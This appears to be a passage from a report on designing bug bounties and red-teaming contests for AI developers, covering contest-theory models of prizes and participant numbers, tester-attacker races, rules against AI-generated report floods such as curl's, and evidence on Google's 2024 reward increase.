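For the easier flaw, ten testers at the old prize do almost as well as two at double the prize, with about half the expected payout. For the harder flaw, the old prize barely exceeds the average cost of finding it, and no number of testers can make up for that. Doubling the prize nearly triples the probability of finding the harder flaw with two testers, but it also raises the expected payout from about $6,600 to $37,300.

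In the Crowdsearch calculations, recruiting more testers was the better choice for hard-to-find flaws because each tester made a single search of fixed size, so covering more ground required more people. Here, two testers can keep searching for as long as the prize justifies it. A designer therefore needs to know whether its current testers would do much more for higher pay or are already close to their limit.

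### Differences in skill

Moldovanu and Sela study an all-pay contest in which people differ in skill and each knows only their own. Effort is easier for more skilled people. The organiser has a fixed sum for prizes and wants to maximise total effort.

In the paper's main example, three contestants compete for total prize money of 1, and each one's cost per unit of effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/2 and 1. With a single prize, the formula gives an effort of 1.55 for the most skilled contestant possible and 0.04 for a weak contestant with a cost of 0.9. Splitting the money into two equal prizes raises the weak contestant's effort to 0.19, because second place now wins a prize. The strongest contestant's effort falls to 0.61, because first place now pays no more than second. Average effort falls from 0.45 to 0.39.

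They prove that one prize is best whenever cost rises in proportion to effort, or more slowly. If cost rises faster than effort, several prizes may be better. When cost rises with the square of effort, the best split in the same example is about 63% for first place and 37% for second. Testers with day jobs may face this kind of rising cost, since they can easily spare a few evenings but find further ones increasingly hard to free up.

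When contestants differ in skill, recruiting more of them can raise total effort. If cost is proportional to effort and there is one prize, expected total effort equals the prize multiplied by the expected skill of the second most skilled contestant, where skill is effort per dollar, because the best contestant only has to try hard enough to beat the next best. In the example, total effort is 1.23 with two contestants, 1.36 with three and 1.71 with ten, and it can't exceed 2. The expected highest effort also rises, from 0.84 with two contestants to 0.93 with ten. Less skilled people try less hard against more rivals, but the most skilled try harder, and a larger group is more likely to include someone very good.

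In a large contest, nearly all the effort comes from the most skilled contestants. The formula gives someone of median skill an effort of 0.30 among three contestants but only 0.0025 among ten, where the most skilled contestant possible exerts 1.83. Someone of median skill has only a 1 in 512 chance of being the best of ten, so they have little reason to try.

Archak and Sundararajan (2009), in *Optimal Design of Crowdsourcing Contests*, conclude that if contestants care only about their average winnings, an organiser should put its whole budget into the top prize, even if it wants several good submissions. If contestants are sufficiently risk-averse, it may do better to offer more prizes than the number of submissions it wants.

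Other models favour sharing the money for different reasons. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, find that shared prizes produce more total effort when luck has heavy tails, meaning that extreme luck is fairly common. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*, show that when programmes compete with each other, a single prize is still best for a wide range of goals based on effort, but an organiser who wants as many people as possible above some level of skill should give equal prizes to the top few. An AI developer looking for one serious flaw would therefore choose a different payment rule from one trying to build a pool of capable testers.

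### Reasons to keep people out

Some economists have argued that an organiser should turn contestants away. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled a research tournament, in which the sponsor pays a fixed prize for the best innovation because it can't observe the research or prove in court how good the results are. He concluded that the sponsor shouldn't let everyone in, because each researcher would do less as the number of contestants grew. One remedy is an entry fee. Moldovanu and Sela mention the American contest to set a standard for high-definition television, which was open to anyone who paid $200,000.

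Fullerton and McAfee (1999) reached the stronger conclusion in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* that two contestants are best when firms differ, because further entrants weaken everyone's incentives (as reported in *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026). *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (2012) finds that if even a minimal entry takes some effort to produce, an organiser who wants the best possible entry does better by charging entrants and adding the money to the top prize.

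Moldovanu and Sela point to the opposite conclusion for an all-pay contest with one prize. If skill is private and the organiser can't tell contestants apart beforehand, limiting their number never raises total effort. Turning people away at random may exclude the most skilled contestant. The case for a small field is stronger when the organiser can tell who is skilled.

Two papers by the same five researchers examine that situation. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an organiser who ranks all registrants by ability, admits the top few and publishes the ability of the best person rejected. Admitting exactly two people to compete for one prize produces the highest individual performance, while the length of the shortlist doesn't affect total performance. Both results hold when a contestant's cost is proportional to performance.

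The calculations above help explain this. Total effort depends on the second most skilled person, who is on any shortlist of two or more. The highest effort depends on how thinly competition spreads the work across contestants. In a very large pool, the top contestants have nearly equal skill, so the formula for equal testers applies. The highest effort is then 0.67V with two finalists and 0.5V with an unlimited field, a ratio of 4/3, which is the advantage the 2026 paper reports for shortlisting.

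The earlier paper, *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), models finalists who know only that they made the shortlist. A shortlist of two again maximizes the highest effort by any one finalist. But total effort is greatest when the shortlist is a fixed share of the pool, up to about 31.6%, and everyone on it except the person who comes last gets an equal prize. The paper explains that a shorter list makes each finalist work harder but leaves fewer people working.

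That result for total effort is hard to accept. In the 2025 model, total effort grows in proportion to the number of people who register, while the prize money stays the same. Each finalist would do a fixed amount of work for expected winnings that shrink towards zero. People who can choose to make no effort, and who judge their chances correctly, won't put in effort worth more than they expect to win. The 2026 paper's results are consistent with this limit, and the paper notes that earlier shortlist models often can't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. It is therefore the better guide, and it gives no reason to prefer a longer shortlist for total effort.

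In both papers, the organiser picks two finalists from a large pool, so neither recommends recruiting only two people. A larger pool is more likely to contain excellent testers. The red-teaming exercise that Kennedy and colleagues described was broadly similar, with an open round and a smaller final. Choosing finalists requires a way to measure skill, although experiments in the 2026 paper suggest that some error in the ranking does little harm. Two finalists are best only for getting the highest effort. A designer who wants to find many distinct flaws would lose the variety that other testers bring.

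### Searching deeply or widely

The all-pay models assume that people choose their effort directly, and they leave out the luck of searching. Ozdenoren and Erkurt bring it back with a model in which each attempt has a fixed cost and produces a result of random quality. After each attempt, a tester either submits a result or tries again, and the best submission wins the prize. This describes a competition for the most severe flaw better than it describes a race to find one particular flaw.

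If testers can make as many attempts as they like, each one keeps going until a result is good enough. The share of results that they would accept is:

**(number of testers × cost of an attempt) / prize**

With a prize of $20,000 and attempts that cost $200 each, two testers each keep trying until they get a result in the top 2%, which takes 50 attempts on average. If there are ten testers, each stops at a result in the top 10%, which takes ten attempts on average. Both groups average 100 attempts in total, at a combined cost equal to the prize. Doubling the prize halves the share of results that testers accept and doubles the number of attempts.

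The results change if testers can make only a few attempts, perhaps because the competition is short or the organiser limits access. The table applies the paper's equations to the same prize and cost. "Best result" is the average position of the winning submission, so a smaller percentage is better. In the last two columns, each tester can make up to five attempts and submit the best one.

| Testers | Unlimited attempts: results accepted | Unlimited attempts: best result | Five attempts: results accepted | Five attempts: best result |
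|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Top 2% | Top 0.7% | Top 6.8% | Top 9.2% |
| 10 | Top 10% | Top 0.9% | Top 3.3% | Top 2.0% |
| 50 | Top 50% | Top 1.0% | Top 48% | Top 1.0% |

Adding testers makes the winning result slightly worse when attempts are unlimited, but much better when each tester gets only five, because two testers can't search deeply enough with so few attempts.

In the figures for five attempts, ten testers are choosier than two, because a middling result is less likely to win against nine rivals. With fifty testers, the chance of winning is so small that they accept almost half of all results. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that Taylor left out the first of these effects when he claimed that an extra contestant always lowers the standard people hold out for. The correction matters when attempts are limited and take little effort. With enough contestants, rivals still discourage effort,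 as Taylor said.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt choose the prize and the number of testers together by working out the best prize for each number of testers and then comparing the results. The organiser wants to maximise the value of the best result minus the prize. With unlimited attempts, two testers are best whatever the distribution of results, but with limited attempts, more than two are best if the distribution has a heavy enough upper tail, meaning that a few results are far more valuable than the rest.

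The best prize size also depends on that upper tail. It rises when exceptional results become more valuable, but doesn't change if the value of every result increases by the same amount. If most jailbreaks are minor and a few are catastrophic, the designer should base the prize on the catastrophic ones. Whether to recruit more people as well depends on how many attempts each person can make.

### What one more bidder is worth

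A result from auction theory seems to favour recruiting more testers. *Auctions versus Negotiations* (Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer, 1996) compares attracting one more bidder with setting the best possible reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept). Under standard assumptions about bidders' private valuations, the extra bidder is worth more to the seller.

Suppose each bidder's valuation of an item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the winner pays the second-highest valuation. With two bidders, the seller earns $33 on average, or about $42 with the best reserve price, $50. With three bidders and no reserve price, the seller earns $50 on average.

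Moldovanu and Sela use this theorem to argue that restricting entry never helps when skill is private. In their setting, total effort follows the same formula as a seller's revenue, with skill replacing the bidder's valuation. Adding one equally promising tester therefore raises total effort more than the best minimum standard would. This is a good argument against spending money to screen out testers who seem about as good as the rest.

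The theorem doesn't show that recruiting more testers is better than offering a larger prize. A reserve price corresponds to a minimum standard for testers, while the prize corresponds to the item on sale. If the item were worth twice as much to everyone, a seller with two bidders would earn $67 on average, and would need five bidders at the original valuations to earn the same. The seller gets the more valuable item for free in this comparison, whereas an organiser has to pay for a larger prize. The theorem doesn't include a comparison of that cost with the cost of recruitment.

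A sale also differs from a bounty because losing bidders keep their money, while losing testers have already spent their time. Applying the theorem to total effort counts even the losing testers' work as a gain for the organiser. This may be reasonable if testers explore different parts of a model and report different flaws. If they all repeat the same search, much of the extra effort produces duplicates, which the organiser must also pay to review.

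The table sets out how the number of people and the size of the prize affect each objective.

| Model | Objective | Effect of more people | Effect of a larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay, equal testers | Total effort | None beyond two | Rises in proportion |
| All-pay, equal testers | Highest effort | Falls from 0.67V towards 0.5V | Rises in proportion |
| Tullock, equal testers | Total effort | Rises from 0.5V towards V | Rises in proportion |
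| Race in which nobody may win | Probability of discovery | Rises to a ceiling | Rises, and so does the ceiling |
| All-pay, private skill, cost proportional to effort | Total effort | Rises as better people join | Rises in proportion |
| Shortlist with a published cut-off | Highest effort | Two finalists are best | Rises in proportion |
| Shortlist with a published cut-off | Total effort | No effect from more finalists | Rises in proportion |
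| Search contest, unlimited attempts | Best result minus prize | Two testers are best | Helps up to a point, which is higher if exceptional results are very valuable |
| Search contest, limited attempts | Best result minus prize | Can help if exceptional results are very valuable | Helps up to a point, which is higher if exceptional results are very valuable |
| Sale by auction | Seller's revenue | One more bidder is worth more than the best reserve price | Not part of the comparison |

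## Models that count attackers and the cost of reviewing reports

The search and contest models above include only people who would report a flaw to the developer. Attackers search too, and if an attacker finds a serious flaw first, the developer may lose far more than the price of a bounty. Recruiting more testers or paying them more therefore has an extra benefit, since it makes it more likely that a tester will find such a flaw before an attacker does. It also brings in more reports to triage.

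### A race between testers and attackers

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models this race as a two-stage game. The vendor first chooses a release date and posts one bounty for severe flaws and another for minor ones. Testers and attackers see these terms, then simultaneously choose how hard to search. Expert testers can look for both kinds of flaw. Less skilled testers look only for minor flaws, and attackers look only for severe ones because minor flaws are worth little to them. The paper focuses on the case in which the severe bounty is attractive enough that experts ignore minor flaws and compete directly with attackers.

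Only the first person to find a severe flaw gains anything, because the vendor pays only for the first report and a successful attack usually alerts the vendor, which then fixes the flaw.

Suppose n testers and m attackers are looking for a severe flaw, which is still in the product with probability K. A tester who finds it first gets the bounty V and recognition worth r, while an attacker gains G. If an effort of e costs either of them ke²/2, their best choices are:

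**Tester's effort = K(V + r) / (k(m + n))**

**Attacker's effort = KG / (k(m + n))**

If the flaw exists, the chance that an attacker finds it first is:

**m/(m + n) × [1 + n × (attacker's effort − tester's effort) / (m + n − 1)]**

When testers and attackers try equally hard, attackers win in proportion to their numbers. A higher bounty makes testers work harder, which lowers the attackers' chance of winning. In this version of the model, the bounty doesn't change how hard attackers work.

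For example, suppose five testers face ten attackers, an attacker would gain $40,000, recognition is worth $10,000, k is $2,000 and there is an even chance that a flaw remains. If it does, attackers find it first 79% of the time without a bounty, 69% with a bounty of $23,000 and 60% with one of $46,000. If a breach would cost the vendor L, the best bounty is:

**V = (L + G − r)/2 − k(m + n)(m + n − 1)/(2mK)**

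With a breach cost of $100,000, the best bounty is $23,000. It rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of breach cost or attacker's gain and falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of recognition. This bounty reduces the vendor's expected cost from breaches and payouts only modestly, from $39,300 without a bounty to $38,200. Gal-Or and colleagues also count a benefit left out of this example, that a bounty's rules stop testers from publishing a flaw before the vendor has fixed it.

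They conclude that a private programme should invite fewer experts than there are attackers, because of crowding out. Their formula gives about five testers for ten attackers, and roughly half the number of attackers in larger races. However, they derive it by holding the bounty constant as testers join, although the best bounty falls. In the example above, the best bounty with eight testers is $3,800. The paper's own profit equation then gives an expected cost of $33,200, which is $5,000 less than with five testers.

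The model therefore doesn't justify the limit. It probably overstates the value of recruitment, though, because it assumes that a tester who makes no effort still has some chance of winning.

### Why more participants can make a bounty less attractive

Some people could be either testers or attackers. In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in *Management Science*, anyone who finds a flaw can report it or misuse it, and people differ in how much they would gain from misuse. A bounty sorts them into three groups:

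- **Cooperative hackers** would gain too little from misuse to search without a bounty, but will search for the reward.
- **Coopetitive hackers** would attack if there were no bounty, but prefer the reward to what they would gain from misuse.
- **Competitive hackers** would gain more from misuse than from the reward, so they attack either way.

The firm benefits when coopetitive hackers report flaws instead of exploiting them, which the paper calls attack diversion. It also benefits because everyone seeking the reward competes with the remaining attackers to find flaws. But the firm has to offer everyone the same bounty, so a reward large enough to divert attackers also draws in cooperative hackers, who were never a threat. The firm must pay them even for flaws its own staff would soon have found.

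This can make a bounty unprofitable. For example, suppose misuse of a flaw would cost the firm $12,000, and one potential attacker could make $10,000 from it. The firm's staff can search at a tenth of an outsider's cost. The race works like the Tullock contest described earlier, so somebody always finds the flaw.

Without a bounty, the firm's expected cost from misuse and its own searching is $1,775. With a $10,000 bounty, the attacker reports instead, and the cost falls to $1,736 if nobody else responds. If one cooperative hacker also joins, the cost rises to $1,814, and if nine join, it rises to $1,882, because payouts become more likely and the staff spend more on searching to avoid them.

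The differences are small, and they depend on the staff being much more efficient than outsiders. If outsiders are better at finding flaws, a larger crowd can help, and the firm may want to raise the bounty as it grows. Otherwise the best bounty may fall as cooperative hackers join, sometimes to zero. One remedy is to pay less for easier work. Apple, for example, offered at most half the maximum reward for a report with a basic demonstration instead of a working exploit.

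Adding cooperative hackers always improves security in this model, even when it reduces profit. An organisation that cares more about preventing misuse than about saving money should therefore invite as many as it can.

### AI-generated reports and the rules against them

Language models have made it easy to write a plausible report, whether or not it describes a real flaw. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. The curl project ran a bounty through the platform HackerOne from April 2019 until January 31, 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

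Before ending the bounty, curl's maintainers tried milder remedies. LWN reports that they asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but submitters stopped admitting it after three or four reports. They also tried public shaming and banned offenders, who could open new accounts. In one 16-hour period in January they received seven reports, none of which identified a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, said they ended the bounty to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*.

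Reports fell at first, but Stenberg cautioned in *Daniel's week* (February 12, 2026) that the drop might be temporary, because curl had left HackerOne at the same time. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026). By April, reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate (*Daniel's week*, April 11, 2026).

By then most of the reports were useful, which Stenberg credited to better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. But in an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he said that each issue took hours to days of work and that higher-quality reports took longer. These reports rarely included a fix.

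Later that month, curl began sending reports of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email and rated 44 of them low (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

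The episode suggests that removing the reward may not reduce the number of reports for long if AI makes searching for bugs easy enough. But AI tools improved and curl changed platforms over the same months, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bounty.

Many platforms and programmes kept paying but made it harder to take part. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists the following rules.

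| Type of rule | Platform or programme | What it requires | Date of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of valid reports | Sherlock | Withholds payouts from testers with too few valid reports, or too low a share of them | July 2023 |
| Cap for newcomers | Immunefi | Allows one report every 24 hours until the first paid report | October 2025 |
| Cap based on reputation | Code4rena | Sets stricter limits for testers with poor records | 2025 |
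| Deposit | Cantina | Keeps the money for spam and refunds it for good-faith mistakes | 2026 |
| Reputation gate | Node.js, on HackerOne | Blocks newcomers who have no record | February 2026 |
| Ban | Bugcrowd | Permanently excludes people who mass-submit low-effort reports | March 2026 |
| Working demonstration | GitHub | Requires proof that each reported flaw works | May 2026 |

Sherlock's rule predates the flood of AI reports. Bugcrowd introduced its bans after its queue grew by 334% in three weeks.

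Such rules can also stop good reports. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but reviewers closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that the keys could be exploited. GitGuardian could have provided that proof only by carrying out an actual attack.

### When barriers to participation pay

Oyama and colleagues ask whether these rules help the vendors that use the platforms. They extend the race model of Gal-Or and colleagues by adding a participation cost, which represents deposits, demonstrations and similar burdens, and a triage cost that the vendor bears.

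The vendor posts a bounty, and expert testers join until the expected payoff from searching only just covers the participation cost. Those who join then race the attackers, whose number stays fixed because they never use the platform. A stricter rule therefore drives away testers but no attackers. The testers who remain have fewer rivals and search harder. With the same effort costs as before, each one's effort is:

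**√(2 × participation cost / k)**

The vendor's cost is:

**Expected breach damage + expected bounties + triage burden × total tester effort**

The triage burden depends on how many reports each unit of searching produces and how much each report costs to review. Oyama and colleagues give an example with ten attackers and a posted bounty of 20.46, in arbitrary units. A new rule raises the participation cost by just over a third, from 0.1285 to 0.1750. The paper's figures imply the following breakdown.

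| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort per tester | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total tester effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Chance that attackers find a remaining severe flaw first | 58% | 81% |
| Expected breach damage | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Expected bounties | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Cost before triage | 13.1 | 14.3 |

Excluding triage, the rule raises the vendor's cost by about 1.18, because the extra breach damage exceeds the saving on bounties. It also cuts total tester effort by 5.57, which saves 5.57 times the triage burden. The rule therefore lowers the vendor's total cost only if the burden is above 1.18/5.57, or about 0.211. At a burden of 0.2, total cost rises slightly from 14.95 to 15.01. At 0.4, it falls from 16.80 to 15.75.

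A platform might not notice that the vendor has become less secure, because the platform's statistics on individual testers improve. Each remaining tester's chance of winning rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

The result changes if the vendor resets its bounty after the rule. At a triage burden of 0.2, this vendor starts with a lower bounty of 17.34 and a pool of 15.0 experts. The new rule would drive all of them away at that bounty. Raising the bounty to 19.67 keeps 6.3 experts, or 42% of the original pool, but the vendor's cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

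In the main example, this vendor never gains from the rule, because it could get fewer reports by lowering its bounty. Oyama and colleagues find, however, that a barrier to participation can help when taking part requires so little of testers that they join even without a bounty. The curl project was in a similar position in 2026, when its maintainers had no reward left to cut.

Oyama and colleagues chose these illustrative numbers to match examples from the earlier model and did not estimate them from data. The triage burden is also not a cost per report that a vendor could look up. They find a break-even burden in all 14 sets of numbers they try, ranging from 0.118 to 1.916, though in five sets the rule empties the pool completely. The break-even burden tends to be higher when a breach costs more, so the rules are most likely to hurt the vendors that would lose the most from a breach. If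 attackers' gains are small enough that attackers win only 5% to 50% of races, the break-even burden falls to between 0.03 and 0.20. The rule would then help, not hurt, at a burden of 0.2.

The model's most serious omission is worthless reports. It counts the experts a rule drives away but not the spam the rule was designed to stop, so it probably understates the rule's benefits. A filter that removed only worthless reports would save on triage without losing any testers, but such filters are hard to build.

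*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* concludes that penalties for invalid or duplicate reports make testers spend more time checking their findings and less time searching. This can hurt a firm that relies on outsiders to find flaws, especially if invalid reports are rare or cheap to handle. Making triage more efficient is usually the better investment, if the technology isn't too expensive.

Vendors can apply one test without estimating the triage burden. According to Oyama and colleagues, a rule has definitely helped if:

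**Savings on triage and bounties > breach cost × fall in valid severe reports**

If a breach costs $100,000 and the vendor receives two fewer valid severe reports, the rule has helped if it saves more than $200,000. If it saves less, it may still have helped, because attackers won't necessarily find the flaws that testers missed.

### How well the race fits AI models

In both race models, a bounty protects the vendor only if testers and attackers look for the same flaws. Evidence from software is mixed. Oyama and colleagues cite data from the research organisation RAND in which the chance that two parties find the same flaw is below 1% over 90 days but about 40% over 14 years. They also cite a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers that found systematic differences between the flaws attackers exploit and those testers report.

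AI tools may increase the overlap between the flaws that testers and attackers find. Elektroniktidningen reports that maintainers now receive the same flaw several days in a row, and attackers can use the same tools as testers. The overlap is harder to judge for jailbreaks, because many different prompts may produce the same harmful answer and an attacker needs only one. A tester seeking a bounty for a universal jailbreak may spend weeks on a method that most attackers would never need. If the two groups rarely find the same jailbreak, paying testers more does little to stop attackers.

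The models also assume that a report lets the vendor close the flaw. If a fix prevents the loss only some of the time, the bounty formula should use the breach cost L multiplied by the probability that the fix works. In the earlier example with five testers, the best bounty falls from $23,000 to $13,000 if fixes work 80% of the time, and no bounty is worth paying if they work less than about 54% of the time. Unreliable fixes also make recruiting more testers less valuable.

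A developer that can block only the reported wording of a jailbreak may therefore get little protection from the report. The race model fits better when a fault in an AI agent's permissions lets it leak one customer's data to another, because the developer can fix that fault.

An attack may not end the race either. Stolen data or a ransom demand often alerts a software vendor, but someone who uses a jailbreak to get dangerous instructions may leave no obvious sign. Several attackers can use the same jailbreak for months. A tester who reports the jailbreak late still helps the developer, whereas in these models a late report is worthless.

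The developer may also bear only a small fraction of the harm when a model helps someone hurt the public. A bounty based on the developer's own losses would then be too low from society's point of view.

The assumption that participation rules burden testers but not attackers seems to fit AI bounties well. A tester may have to apply, prove their identity and sign a confidentiality agreement, while an attacker may need only an ordinary account.

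## What bug bounty records show about higher rewards and larger crowds

Designers need numbers that the theoretical models can't supply, most importantly how many more flaws people report when rewards rise or a programme admits more testers. Economists measure the response to pay with the supply elasticity, the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. If a 10% higher reward brings in 2% more findings, the elasticity is 0.2.

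The elasticity also determines what an extra finding costs. An organiser that raises the reward pays more for every finding, including those it would have received anyway. If the reward is R and the elasticity is η, then for a small increase:

**Cost of one more finding = R + R/η**

Suppose a programme pays $1,000 each for 100 findings a year. At an elasticity of 0.2, a 10% increase in the reward brings in two more findings and raises the total payout from $100,000 to $112,200, or $6,100 for each extra finding. If the organiser instead recruited more testers at the old reward, each extra finding would cost $1,000 plus outreach, vetting and extra triage. Recruiting is cheaper as long as those added costs are less than the reward divided by the elasticity, about $5,000 for each extra finding. If the elasticity were 2, that limit would be $500.

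### Google's 2024 reward increase

The most detailed evidence on rewards comes from Google. In July 2024 it roughly tripled the top rewards in its main bounty programme, after barely changing them since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive products rose from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July to December 2024. The researchers work at Google and used internal records that outsiders can't see.

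The researchers counted distinct vulnerabilities, after Google's reviewers had merged duplicates and dismissed invalid reports, and left out findings from special grants and in-person events. The programmes with higher rewards were the main one and a cloud programme that Google split off from it in October 2024. Together these received 957 findings from 487 people, according to the paper, although its monthly averages add up to 927. The comparison group was Google's programmes for abuse and open-source software, whose posted rewards stayed much the same and which received 367 findings from 199 people.

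| | Programmes with higher rewards | Comparison programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Findings a month, before | 35.4 | 14.9 |
| Findings a month, after | 48.3 | 16.5 |
| Change in findings | +37% | +11% |
| Average payment per finding, before | $1,507 | $1,783 |
| Average payment per finding, after | $4,175 | $3,142 |
| Change in average payment | +177% | +76% |
| Elasticity | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 95% interval for the elasticity | 0.09 to 0.45 | −0.70 to 1.80 |

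Google received about 13 more findings a month, and the averages imply that its monthly payouts rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. The increase works out to roughly $11,500 for each extra finding, over seven times the old average payment.

The elasticity of 0.21 may be too low because it is calculated from average payments, not posted rewards. Average payments rose by 76% even in the comparison programmes, presumably because people happened to report flaws that earned more. Part of the 177% rise probably also came from a shift towards more valuable flaws, rather than from higher rewards. If rewards for comparable flaws had only doubled, the same increase in findings would give an elasticity of 0.37.

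The formula also matters when a change is this large. Many economists would compare the logarithms of the two changes, so that a rise and its reversal give the same elasticity. Google's elasticity is 0.31 on that measure.

### Whether higher rewards caused the increase

Findings vary from month to month, so Wang and colleagues used several methods to check whether the change in July 2024 was more than chance. The simplest compares the monthly averages before and after, and gives an increase of 12.9 findings a month (95% interval 3.9 to 22.0). But this increase would also include any gradual growth unrelated to rewards.

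A regression discontinuity design allows for such growth. The researchers fitted one line to the months before the reward increase and another to the months after it, then measured the gap between the lines in July 2024. If nothing else changed then, the gap is the effect of the higher rewards. They estimated a jump of 13.1 findings a month, but the interval runs from −2.5 to 28.6, so the data are also consistent with no jump.

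A serious flaw can take months to find, so any effect may appear gradually rather than as a sudden jump. The researchers therefore also tested whether findings grew faster after July 2024. They estimated that monthly growth increased by 3.7 findings, with an interval from −0.6 to 8.0. A Chow test also showed that two separate lines fit the data better than a single line. This is evidence that something changed around that time, though the test can't identify the cause.

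The comparison programmes give some support to the reward explanation. If findings in the main and cloud programmes had grown by the same 11%, Google would have received about 39 a month, nine fewer than it did. The researchers also ran placebo tests, treating one of the comparison programmes as if it had raised its rewards, and found no similar effect. Because they had only three groups of data, they used these tests as a visual check, not as formal statistical evidence.

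The cloud programme is the strongest reason for doubt. Google (2025) reports that the programme's launch placed more than 150 cloud products in the top two reward tiers and led to the discovery of over 200 distinct vulnerabilities within a few months. The publicity may have attracted people who had not noticed the July increase.

When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud flaws, the rise in total findings disappeared. Before the split, about 40% of the main programme's findings concerned cloud products. That share and the 500 findings left after the removal imply that cloud findings roughly doubled, from about 14 a month to 29, while other findings stayed at around 20 a month.

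That doesn't prove rewards had no effect on the total. The cloud programme offered similarly high rewards, so some of its growth could be a delayed response to them. In December, Google also offered a small group of top researchers in the main programme a large grant, which drew them away from ordinary bounty work. Still, the 37% figure isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of tripling rewards.

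### More serious flaws and fewer middling ones

The evidence is firmer for the most valuable flaws. Google sorts its products into tiers, from Tier 0, where a flaw could have global impact, to Tier 3, which includes acquired companies and low-priority products. It often pays nothing for flaws without a tier. The table gives approximate monthly numbers, calculated from the shares in the paper.

| Tier | Highest posted reward, before | Highest posted reward, after | Findings a month, before | Findings a month, after |
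|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $31,337 | $101,010 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 1 | $31,337 | $101,010 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | $31,337 | $75,000 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | $5,000 | $5,000, or $10,000 for some acquisitions | 6 | 10 |
| None | Not listed | Not listed | 17 | 23 |

Tier 0 findings increased about tenfold. The increase is still clear when cloud flaws are excluded, so the cloud launch probably doesn't explain it. The number of reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good also rose, from about 1.5 to 5.7 a month.

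Tier 2 findings fell, even though their rewards had also risen. Some people probably moved from ordinary products to the most sensitive ones, where they could now earn more. A bounty with several reward levels therefore changes what people look for as well as how much they search. An AI developer that raised its reward for universal jailbreaks might receive fewer reports of other failures.

Most of the increase in total findings came from Tier 3 and from flaws without a tier, which together gained about ten findings a month. Higher rewards are a less convincing explanation for this increase. People may have found minor flaws during the additional searching, or the cloud launch may have attracted less experienced people.

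Wang and colleagues report a much higher elasticity for high-value flaws than for flaws in general. The Tier 0 estimate is very uncertain because, calculated from the shares, there were only six findings in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. If findings arrive independently and at random, the true rate could have risen anywhere from fourfold to thirtyfold. Rewards rose by 200%, so the elasticity could be anywhere between about 1.5 and 15.

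Even at an elasticity of 1.5, the lowest in that range, higher rewards would be a reasonable way to get serious flaws, because one more finding would cost 1.7 times the reward, compared with six times at an elasticity of 0.2. If Google valued only findings in the top two tiers, the entire increase in its payouts bought about six more of them a month, at roughly $24,000 each.

The result is weaker when seriousness is measured by the severity of the flaw rather than the importance of the product. The share of findings that reviewers rated high or critical rose by about 15%, which could easily be chance. The share rated low also rose, from about 2% to 5%. Higher rewards seem to have drawn people to Google's most important products without clearly making the typical flaw more severe.

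The increase in top findings may also have been partly temporary. Tier 0 and exceptionally good reports tapered off later in 2025, and the researchers suggest that the remaining flaws may have become harder to find. Total findings kept growing, and Google paid a record $17 million across all its bounties that year, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. But by then other companies had raised their rewards and AI tools for finding bugs had spread, so the 2025 figures are weak evidence of what the July 2024 reward increase did.

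### Veterans and a few productive newcomers

Wang and colleagues wanted to see whether Google's existing testers had searched harder or new ones had arrived, so they classed anyone who had reported to the programme before July 2024 as a veteran.

Veterans found more Tier 0 flaws and wrote more exceptionally good reports than before, as the contest models predict. The veterans already knew the programme, so the researchers suggest that they had always been able to find such flaws but had not thought the effort worthwhile.

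The number of newcomers each month hardly changed after the reward increase, and most never found a valid flaw. But a small group who arrived after the increase found more flaws, including more high-value ones, in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. The most productive of this group did not come from other Google programmes.

Higher rewards therefore attracted some kinds of testers more than others. The researchers' explanation is that most participants are "incidental", meaning that they come across flaws while using Google's products or look for them as a hobby. They need a payment that covers the trouble of writing a report, but a larger one makes little difference to them. Professionals compare what companies pay and work where they can earn the most for their time.

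If that is right, other companies probably lost some of what Google gained. Wang and colleagues knew of no major competitor that raised its rewards during the study period, so Google's rewards rose relative to the rest of the market. An AI developer that raises its rewards alone might attract testers in the same way. If every developer raised rewards, they would mostly compete for the same testers, and the total number of serious findings would rise by less.

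### A similar elasticity on HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated the elasticity across many companies, using data from the bounty platform HackerOne. They had more than 3,800 observations from August 2014 to January 2020, each giving the number of valid reports one programme received in one month. Their estimate for the median is between 0.1 and 0.2.

HackerOne researchers earned a median of $800 per bounty. At that reward, the cost of one more valid report is between $4,800 and $8,800 under the formula. Sridhar and Ng conclude that a company with little money can still benefit from a bug bounty program, because it would receive almost as many reports as a company that pays somewhat more.

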